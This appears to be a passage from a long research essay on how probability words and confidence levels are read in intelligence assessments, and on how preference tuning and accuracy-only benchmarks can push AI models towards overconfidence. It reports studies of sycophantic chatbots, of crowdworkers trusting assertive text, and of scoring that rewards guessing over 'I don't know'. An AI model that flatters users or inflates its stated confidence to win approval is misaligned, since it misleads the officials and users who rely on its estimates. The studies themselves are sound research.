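The link and the mouse-over had little effect because fewer than half of the people who had them used them. Those who clicked on the link did so for about two statements in eight. This is evidence against the usual practice of explaining the scale once, in a box that readers can skip.

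The overlap column understates agreement. Wintle and colleagues divided the shared part of the two ranges by their combined span, so a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–70% would score only 40%, even though that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. The best estimates are a fairer measure, but nearly one in five fell outside a range that the reader had just seen in brackets. Some of these readers may have answered with their own opinion of Afghanistan's prospects.

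Readers again disagreed most about "unlikely". Their best estimates of its meaning averaged 29%, which is inside the official range, but the standard deviation was 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that positive words make people think of reasons why something would happen, while negative words only vaguely suggest that it won't. Whatever the cause, the result supports Kent's worry about calling a grave risk "improbable", since readers agree least about negative words.

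In a 2021 experiment, Mandel and Irwin added a condition missing from earlier work, in which readers saw the numerical range without the word. They used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%. Participants in Canada and the United States first saw the scale, then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Among the 902 who had seen the scale with its numbers, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate inside the official range. The figure was 69% both for those who read the word with the range and for those who read the range alone, so adding the word to the range did not improve agreement.

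The people who read only words gave a median answer of about 50% whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely", which is odd because Wintle's readers put the two words 44 points apart. Nearly a quarter answered exactly 50%, which people often say when they mean "I don't know". The forecast may also have encouraged this answer because it was about whether *half* of the civilians would survive. Once Mandel and Irwin excluded answers at or next to 50%, the medians moved into the official ranges, but readers still agreed better with the numbers than with the words.

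Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake. A minister can ask an adviser what "likely" means, but she will ask only if she realizes she might have misunderstood, and she has no reason to suspect this when the word is familiar.

### Words that carry advice

Probability words also suggest what to do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. This is a concern for intelligence services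 that want to stay out of policy, because an analyst's choice of phrase could influence a decision without misstating the odds.

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which writers exploited the looseness of words when they wanted to persuade. In one, participants described the probabilities of abstract events to online readers. In the other, academic researchers described the size of effects in economics papers to government policymakers. For example, an expert who knows that a probability is 57% but wants the reader to believe it is higher could write "probable". That word is defensible, and many readers will imagine a higher number, whereas "66%" would be a lie and "57%" might not persuade anyone. If raters like this sort of wording, preference tuning could favour it without any intent to mislead.

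### "Likely", with low confidence

The Torvia assessment gave a 65% chance of a missile test, worded as "likely", and stated low confidence. A customer who reads this correctly keeps the estimate at about 65% but expects that new evidence could change it a lot.

Suppose one more good report is due next month, and it is equally likely to raise the estimate to 90% or lower it to 40%. The right estimate for now is 65%, the average of the two. If the analysts had high confidence, the same report might move the estimate only to 60% or 70%.

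Suppose a minister should call up reserves whenever the chance of a test is above 50%. If the 65% estimate is given with high confidence, she has no reason to wait for the report, because she would call them up whatever it said. If it is given with low confidence, the report has an even chance of changing her decision, so she should wait if waiting would do little harm. But if she has to decide today, she should call them up in either case, because the chance is still 65%.

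She might mistake "low confidence" for "less likely", mentally lower 65% to 45%, and leave the reserves at home. Or she might ignore the confidence level and so not see that waiting could be worthwhile.

Some probability words don't make sense with some confidence levels. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written around 2019, contrasts two invented assessments. In one, Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, with moderate confidence, which is plausible. In the other, Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, with low confidence, which the paper calls nonsensical. An estimate that high cannot rest on weak evidence, because it is unlikely to fall far. If it is 97% today, the estimates that might follow the next report must average 97%, and none can exceed 100%, so the chance that the report will cut it to 50% is at most 6%.

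The National Intelligence University paper reports that senior officials found it confusing when assessments put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and complained about it. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered the drafters of the most senior products to separate them, and the rule became part of ICD 203 in 2015. The paper concludes that the confusion continued, and that analysts seem to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most products. Its evidence comes from customer comments and internal discussions, so it doesn't show how common the misreadings are.

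In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) reports two experiments with 275 and 796 people. Participants read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities, and said how far they supported approving or delaying each operation. Some saw only the words for likelihood and confidence. Others also saw a probability scale or a printed range, which in some versions was wider when confidence was lower. The scales and ranges helped people understand the likelihood words, but nothing helped them understand confidence. They did not properly adjust the width of their own ranges or their decisions about the operations to the stated confidence level.

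Intelligence analysts make similar mistakes. Mandel and Irwin ran two further experiments, the first with 481 people, including 41 analysts, and the second with 624. A lower confidence level shifted people's estimates of the probability more than it widened the range around them, as when the minister lowers 65% to 45%.

In a third experiment, with 510 people, participants' approval of the operation did follow the confidence level more closely when Duke explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from.

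Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) split analytic confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion about it, and how much new information could change the estimate. Each affected national security professionals' decisions differently, and even inexperienced forecasters could tell them apart. So people seem able to use the ideas behind a confidence level when someone explains them, but the label "low confidence" alone gives them too little information. ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain the basis for their confidence, and on this evidence the explanation is more useful to the customer than the level.

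### The dispute over numbers

Many practitioners object to using numbers instead of probability words, even if readers understand numbers better. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief calls even the present scale of words "restrictive and cumbersome", and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer. Others fear that a customer will mistake "65%" for the result of a calculation and act too boldly on it. In his widely used textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages in its products.

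Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser compared responses to probability words and percentages among 407 national security officials, most of them senior US officers at two military colleges, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one scenario, special forces could raid a compound in Syria to rescue three hostages. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, the raid was "very likely" to succeed. The other half read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. All participants rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

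Participants were no more willing to act when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. Among the 199 officials who read only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. The other 208 officials read three scenarios, and overall the format made no clear difference to their support for acting. The experiment is strong evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them more cautious.

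Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser do not settle why numbers had this effect. The words may have made the raid sound better than the numbers did. In the pooled studies, people took "likely" and "very likely" to mean 69% and 85% on average, a little above the figures in the numerical version. The scenario also called civilian casualties "unlikely", which people took to mean 16% on average, whereas the matching number on the experiment's evenly spaced scale would be about 35%. If so, the people who saw numbers were simply responding to the risks that the analysts meant to describe.

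People writing the estimates did perform worse with numbers in a second experiment, which asked participants to judge the chances that statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those using words. The gap in scores depends on how the words are converted into numbers, and it shrank to 6% when the researchers used Mosteller and Youtz's averages. It disappeared among the better half of the forecasters. Friedman's later survey of officials found similar overconfidence in words and numbers, so this problem may be modest, and the researchers expect training to reduce it.

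Analysts might also fear that using numbers will hurt their reputations, since a number makes an error easier to see. The evidence on this is mixed. Collins and Mandel found that when an event forecasters had called improbable happened anyway, those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event did not happen, those who had used words were more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

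### What rounding costs

Critics who complain of false precision also claim that the difference between 60% and 70% is noise in world politics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this claim on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to the coarse steps that probability words allow and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, including when the steps came from scales recommended to intelligence analysts, so the extra detail was not just noise.

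The Brier score shows how this loss arises. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q. The event happens with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − q)², and otherwise the penalty is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. If an analyst who believes 56% writes "likely" and the customer reads it as 67.5%, the middle of the range for that word, the penalty is about 0.013, which is small but brings no benefit.

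Misreading can add a larger error. If the analyst means 40% by "unlikely" and the customer takes it to mean 15%, the misunderstanding adds 0.0625 to the error score. The Canadian analysts' average score for all their forecasts was 0.074, so a misunderstanding of this size would nearly double the error. Printing the number beside the word greatly reduces both kinds of error.

Rounding reduces the accuracy of some forecasts more than others. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that using too few categories throws away information from the most accurate forecasters. Friedman said that precision was especially useful for very rare events. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, and a government preparing for a nuclear attack would want to know which its analysts meant.

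These findings count against the former analyst's proposal to cut the scale to four steps. Tournament forecasters, though, knew that someone would score them, and an analyst who has never had that feedback may not know enough to tell 60% from 70%. The former analyst is also right that a scale doesn't help if nobody uses it. But Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in the Canadian unit got used to putting numbers beside their words, after first resisting for fear of seeming falsely scientific. Friedman, Baker and colleagues also recommend keeping the words and adding numbers to them.

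### The right word in a machine's draft

A program could check whether an assistant uses only the permitted terms and whether each term matches the assistant's own estimate. A draft could pass both checks and still mislead, because the customer may read "unlikely" as 15% when the assistant's estimate is 40%. Printing "unlikely (20–45%)" or the estimate itself would reduce this risk, and software can easily do this in every sentence.

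To convey confidence, the assistant has to give its reasons as well as a printed range or a label, as the Torvia assessment written to standard does.

Raters in preference tuning also have to interpret probability words. If one rater takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 85%, the first could judge a well-calibrated sentence timid while the second judges it overconfident, and the reward model would learn from both judgments.

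## Experiments on how readers respond to confident and hedged answers

Preference tuning rewards what raters like, so a preference for confident text could make an assistant write more confidently even if such text never misled anyone. How intelligence customers use an assessment matters more than whether they like it. A minister might make a better decision with a hedged draft they found irritating than with a confident one they enjoyed. Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to study whether readers like an answer and whether they rely on it.

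### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two invented financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

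The rule can easily mislead. Suppose one adviser gives a stock a 65% chance of rising and another gives it 95%. Both predict a rise, so they will be right or wrong together, and the second is only more confident. Yet in the third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct calls the students thought he had made.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated how sure an adviser sounds from how much uncertainty the advice contains. For example, an adviser can say "I am not sure, but the home team will win", or say firmly that the home team has a 70% chance. Across 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not judge advisers more harshly for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing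 between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception: participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". This is awkward for intelligence services because "probable" is one of the terms in ICD 203.

The calibrated adviser in Price and Stone's experiments also gave probabilities, and the students still liked him less. Perhaps people are happy with a probability instead of a flat prediction, but prefer 95% to 65% when they can choose between the two. If raters behave this way, they would accept estimative language but favour the more extreme estimate.

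The standards call for analysts to express both kinds of uncertainty that Gaertig and Simmons distinguished. In the Torvia assessment, "likely" expresses uncertainty about the event and should not lower readers' opinion of the analyst. "We have low confidence in this judgment" sounds more like an unsure adviser speaking. Readers may forgive it because the reasons follow at once, but these studies don't settle whether they do. If they don't, raters would object mainly to the sentence on analytic confidence.

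### How paid raters judge assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to do much the same job as the raters in preference tuning. The workers judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, nearly all written by language models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

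In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

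Texts that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which caused which, because good answers may sound more assertive. The error counts are better evidence, since the researchers deliberately varied the tone and compared the raters with a separate check. However, they did that check themselves and concede that it is not strictly unbiased.

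Under the cautious instruction, the models also had to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. The resulting text is something like the advice of Gaertig and Simmons's adviser who is "not sure", and very little like the work of an analyst who gives a probability and explains the evidence. So the experiment shows that raters give lower scores to diffident text and trust assertive text too much, but it doesn't show how they would score an assessment written to ICD 203. The preference data that developers collect would be better evidence on that.

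### A preference for agreement

People may also like an answer because it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants read about a personal dispute from an online forum and imagined themselves as the person whom the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat.

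Participants who got the approving replies became more convinced they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. They rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

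In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced them just as much. A "drafted with AI" label may therefore lower a reader's opinion of an assessment without reducing its influence. Participants also often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

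In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version of the chat model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most participants preferred talking to the first. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Since the alternative to flattery was harsh, the preference for a sycophantic model over a fair-minded one could be smaller than these figures suggest.

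The experiments also varied the assistant's agreement with the user rather than its confidence, and they concerned private quarrels. An official who has publicly backed a policy may have a similar personal stake in whether an assessment supports it. Participants' greater wish to return to the agreeing assistant also resembles the behaviour of Kent's planner, who favoured whoever would give him an answer. But Cheng and colleagues did not test political or professional judgments, so these comparisons remain analogies.

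### What readers think a model knows

Studies of reliance first need to establish whether readers can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see.

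For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate only about 59–60% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information about reliability in the models' internal probabilities.

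For the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This part of the result is weaker because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so a reader who expected their usual performance would understandably have been overconfident. Readers' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

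Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", some "I am somewhat sure" and some "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. Readers also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them spot wrong answers. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The effect of length complicates the idea that readers prefer confident text because it is simple. The Torvia assessment written to standard is nearly three times as long as the confident paragraph, and some readers might trust it more for that reason alone.

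In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were closer to the truth. But participants who also had to answer the questions themselves did not answer more accurately. Knowing that a model is probably wrong is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right answer. It might be more useful to an intelligence customer, who can postpone a decision or ask for more collection.

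The models in that study are now old. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger experiment, using data from June 2025. Each of 5,151 American AI users looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a sentence about how far sources agreed, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

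At first, participants could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.78 and 3.63, respectively, on a five-point scale. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and an instruction to calculate acceleration by multiplying force by mass. Participants who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence gave high-confidence answers an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Expressed confidence therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did, though both effects were small.

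Percentages earned slightly less initial trust than labels or source icons, which is relevant to the dispute over numbers in intelligence assessments. The percentage for high confidence was 85%, which makes the remaining 15% explicit in a way the label does not, so a rater who compared the two might prefer the label. Yet most of the eight people Warren and colleagues had interviewed beforehand said they preferred percentages. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work, which would be a reason for the reader not to check it.

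Once participants learned the truth, the type of indicator no longer made a difference. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Warren and colleagues stress that confident errors reduced trust further, and recommend cautious indicators. But averaged over right and wrong answers, the change in trust differed by only about 0.15 points between high and low confidence. Being wrong reduced trust in the chatbot far more than being confident did, and only after the correct answer was revealed.

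*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who made decisions with AI advice were more confident in those decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation they saw did not change their overall confidence.

### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined how people answered questions when they could consult an AI whose advice was wrong by design. Constantin (2026) reported the results in The Next Web in July 2026, in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. When people could consult the AI, their "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and their confidence rose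 from 30% to 76%.

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They picked details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The small model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In all but the first experiment, they showed participants answers generated in advance. Participants could always decline to answer.

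The three headline results come from different parts of the project. The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of several:

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% |

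The accuracy figures combine the groups that were not paid for accuracy, and the confidence figures come from experiment 2. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as a search engine's summary does, and the effect was just as large.

Payment helped only a little. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, the paid group without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and the paid group with AI lost about six cents. Paid participants with AI consulted it less often and got more answers right than the unpaid group with AI.

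The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how good AI advice usually is. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. It is more interesting that people gave wrong answers when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must also have led some people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

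Two gaps make these findings harder to apply to intelligence work. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right, and relying on it would often be sensible. They also didn't vary the tone of the advice, so the effect may come from having any answer at all, or a hedged answer might have left people more willing to admit ignorance. The worry for analysts is that once they have a fluent draft, they will no longer notice that the evidence cannot answer the question.

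### What feedback changes

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested when people learn to discount confident advisers who are often wrong. Participants, most of them students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. The invented advisers were either very confident (about 95% sure on average) or unsure (about 30%), and either right or wrong five times in a row.

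When participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, they gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest credibility ratings. Accuracy determined how far they followed the advice, and confidence made no clear difference. Without that feedback, participants followed the confident adviser more, whether he was right or wrong, moving 93% of the way from their own guess towards his advice, compared with 60% for the unsure adviser.

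A third group could find out how accurate the adviser was, but only by giving up a lottery ticket for each photograph. Among participants with an unsure adviser, 53% gave up a ticket at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Participants were therefore less likely to check bad advice when the adviser was confident. This is a particular danger when checking takes effort, as it does with a long draft full of endnotes.

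Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found much the same with AI. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model had been right in every earlier conversation for some people and wrong in every one for others. When people got feedback after each conversation, they went along with the model 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case.

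Participants relied heavily on the model from the beginning, and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes. Of the advisers' tactics, flattery was most closely associated with success. In an experiment comparing language models with human advisers, participants trusted the models more, 83% to 65%.

Hedging does not always make people rely less on advice. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one experiment, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to show its uncertainty, though the difference was not always statistically clear. An analyst who gives a range may therefore be more persuasive than one who gives a single figure. These results fit the earlier finding that people dislike an adviser's self-doubt more than uncertainty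 about the event.

### Are intelligence customers different?

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, crowdworkers and members of online panels. They are reasonable stand-ins for some of the raters who train assistants. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did nearly the same job as those raters, although developers can also hire specialists and train them to check facts. These participants are much weaker stand-ins for a minister or a general, and none of the experiments gave an official an AI-drafted intelligence assessment.

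Customers may know a great deal about the subject, unlike most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants. When those participants overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. An ambassador who has spent years in a country should do better. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident of their answer, which suggests that prior knowledge helps. Habits of thought may matter too. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow certainty.

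But senior officials can also judge probabilities poorly, as the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey did. A customer who is sure of the wrong answer may welcome a confident assessment that agrees with her. And expertise on a country doesn't let her inspect a secret source whose reliability the assistant has overstated.

Customers also deal with the same agencies for years, which gives them time to learn whom to trust. The experiments suggest that time is not enough without feedback, and feedback on intelligence is slow and hard to interpret. The bad advisers in the laboratory were wrong every time, which made them easier to detect than an assistant that claims to be 95% sure of its forecasts and is right 80% of the time. Over ten independent forecasts, such an assistant has about a 38% chance of making no more than one mistake, which would give a customer little reason for suspicion.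 Many forecasts can never be clearly judged right or wrong, because the wording was vague or because the government acted on the warning and changed the outcome.

The first reader of an AI draft will usually be an analyst who knows the subject, can open the sources and has to defend the result to a manager. The Canadian forecasters worked under that kind of scrutiny and were underconfident. Marcoccia and colleagues' payments of 10 cents had a mild effect in the same direction, and analysts have more at stake because their reputations depend on their work. Analysts are therefore much better placed than the experiments' participants to resist a confident draft, provided that they check it. Sah and colleagues found that people checked confident advisers least, which gives some reason to doubt that analysts always will.

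## Why training on preferences could raise stated confidence

If only 60% of raters prefer the flat prediction about Torvia to the version written to standard, an assistant trained on their choices with the usual objective can still end up writing flat predictions more than 90% of the time.

### From choices to rewards

Developers first have to turn raters' choices into scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward, and makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

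P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a larger gap gives a more lopsided one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard way to fit the rewards. For every recorded choice, the reward model incurs a loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is about 0.11 if the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. Developers use the same logarithmic penalty to train base models on text, and in both cases it is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate. If 60% of raters choose the flat version, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

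The reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of raters' choices while containing no information about missiles.

### How training amplifies a small preference

The developer then adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards. If reward were the only goal, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a majority of 51% would then be enough to eliminate the other answer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference tuning.)

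Developers subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty keeps the answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It equals a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. A smaller β lets training move the assistant further from the starting model.

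With only two possible answers, the optimum is easy to derive. Let F be the reward of the flat version and S the reward of the version to standard. The starting model writes the flat version with probability x₀ and the trained one with probability x. Training maximises

xF + (1 − x)S − β[x ln(x/x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x₀))]

At the maximum, a small change in x makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

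x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) × exp((F − S)/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the flat version by a fixed factor. By the same reasoning, as Rafailov and colleagues show, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), however many answers there are.

Suppose the starting model writes the flat version 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and β is 0.1. A reward gap of ln 1.5 then multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The new odds are 14.4 to 1, so the trained assistant writes the flat version 93.5% of the time. The result changes a lot with the raters' preference and with β:

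| Raters who prefer the flat version | Flat versions after training, β = 0.5 | Flat versions after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 36% | 93.5% |

Both values of β are realistic for research models. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Their method trains the assistant directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum, so skipping the reward model doesn't prevent the amplification. A better reward model wouldn't help either, because the distortion remains even when the rewards represent raters' preferences perfectly, as Xiao and colleagues show.

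The example is heavily simplified, and its 60% figure is invented. A real assistant can word a forecast in countless ways, and raters weigh tone against length, detail and much else. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers can stop early, as OpenAI appears to have done, according to Xiao and colleagues. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote the flat version only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 37%, and if it never did, the rate would stay at zero.

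Amplification can produce overconfidence even when raters don't prefer confident wording. Suppose the assistant can say only that Torvia will test or that it won't, and starts by saying "will" 65% of the time. Suppose 65% of raters also choose "will", because they think a test is coming. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, the trained assistant would say "will" 99.9% of the time, and its internal probabilities would no longer reflect the uncertainty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also blames the KL penalty for giving majority opinions too much weight, and reports that a modified penalty improved the calibration of models' internal probabilities.

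### What a forecast score would punish

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If the true chance of a test is 65%, a forecast of 65% has an expected score of 0.2275. A forecast of 95% adds the square of the 30-point error and scores 0.3175, and a flat "will", read as 100%, scores 0.35. The logarithmic penalty used to train base models is also proper, which is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, expect base models to be roughly calibrated. If rescaling a whole group of probabilities would lower the loss, training should already have done so.

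A preference score doesn't penalise exaggeration in this way. Raters who can't know whether Torvia will test can judge only the text, so "95%" gets the same reward whether the true chance is 65% or 30%. The assistant therefore gets the highest reward by giving whichever number raters like best. Expert raters with good estimates of their own would weaken this effect, since they could prefer the forecast closest to theirs.

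Telling raters the outcome would not solve this. If they always chose the forecast closer to what happened, a forecast of 95% would beat one of 65% in 65% of the comparisons. The reward gap would be ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in favour of the exaggerated forecast. The Brier score avoids this because it reflects the size of each error, whereas a vote counts every comparison equally. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 95% gains 0.12 over one of 65% when the test happens and loses 0.48 when it doesn't. To reward honest probabilities, developers need both known outcomes and a proper scoring rule, which some trials of remedies have combined.

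In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) draws the much broader conclusion that preference tuning makes models structurally indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluent, confident answers and punish admissions of ignorance. That goes too far for facts that raters can check. Kalai and colleagues count RLHF among the methods that have reduced false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The argument is much stronger for forecasts and for claims that rest on a secret source, because ordinary raters can't check either.

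### Tests that reward guessing

Tests can also encourage confident answers without any human raters. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, note that tests usually give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

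Developers use such tests to choose between models, data and training methods, so the incentive can shape an assistant even if nobody trains it on the test. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a factual quiz. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

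A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

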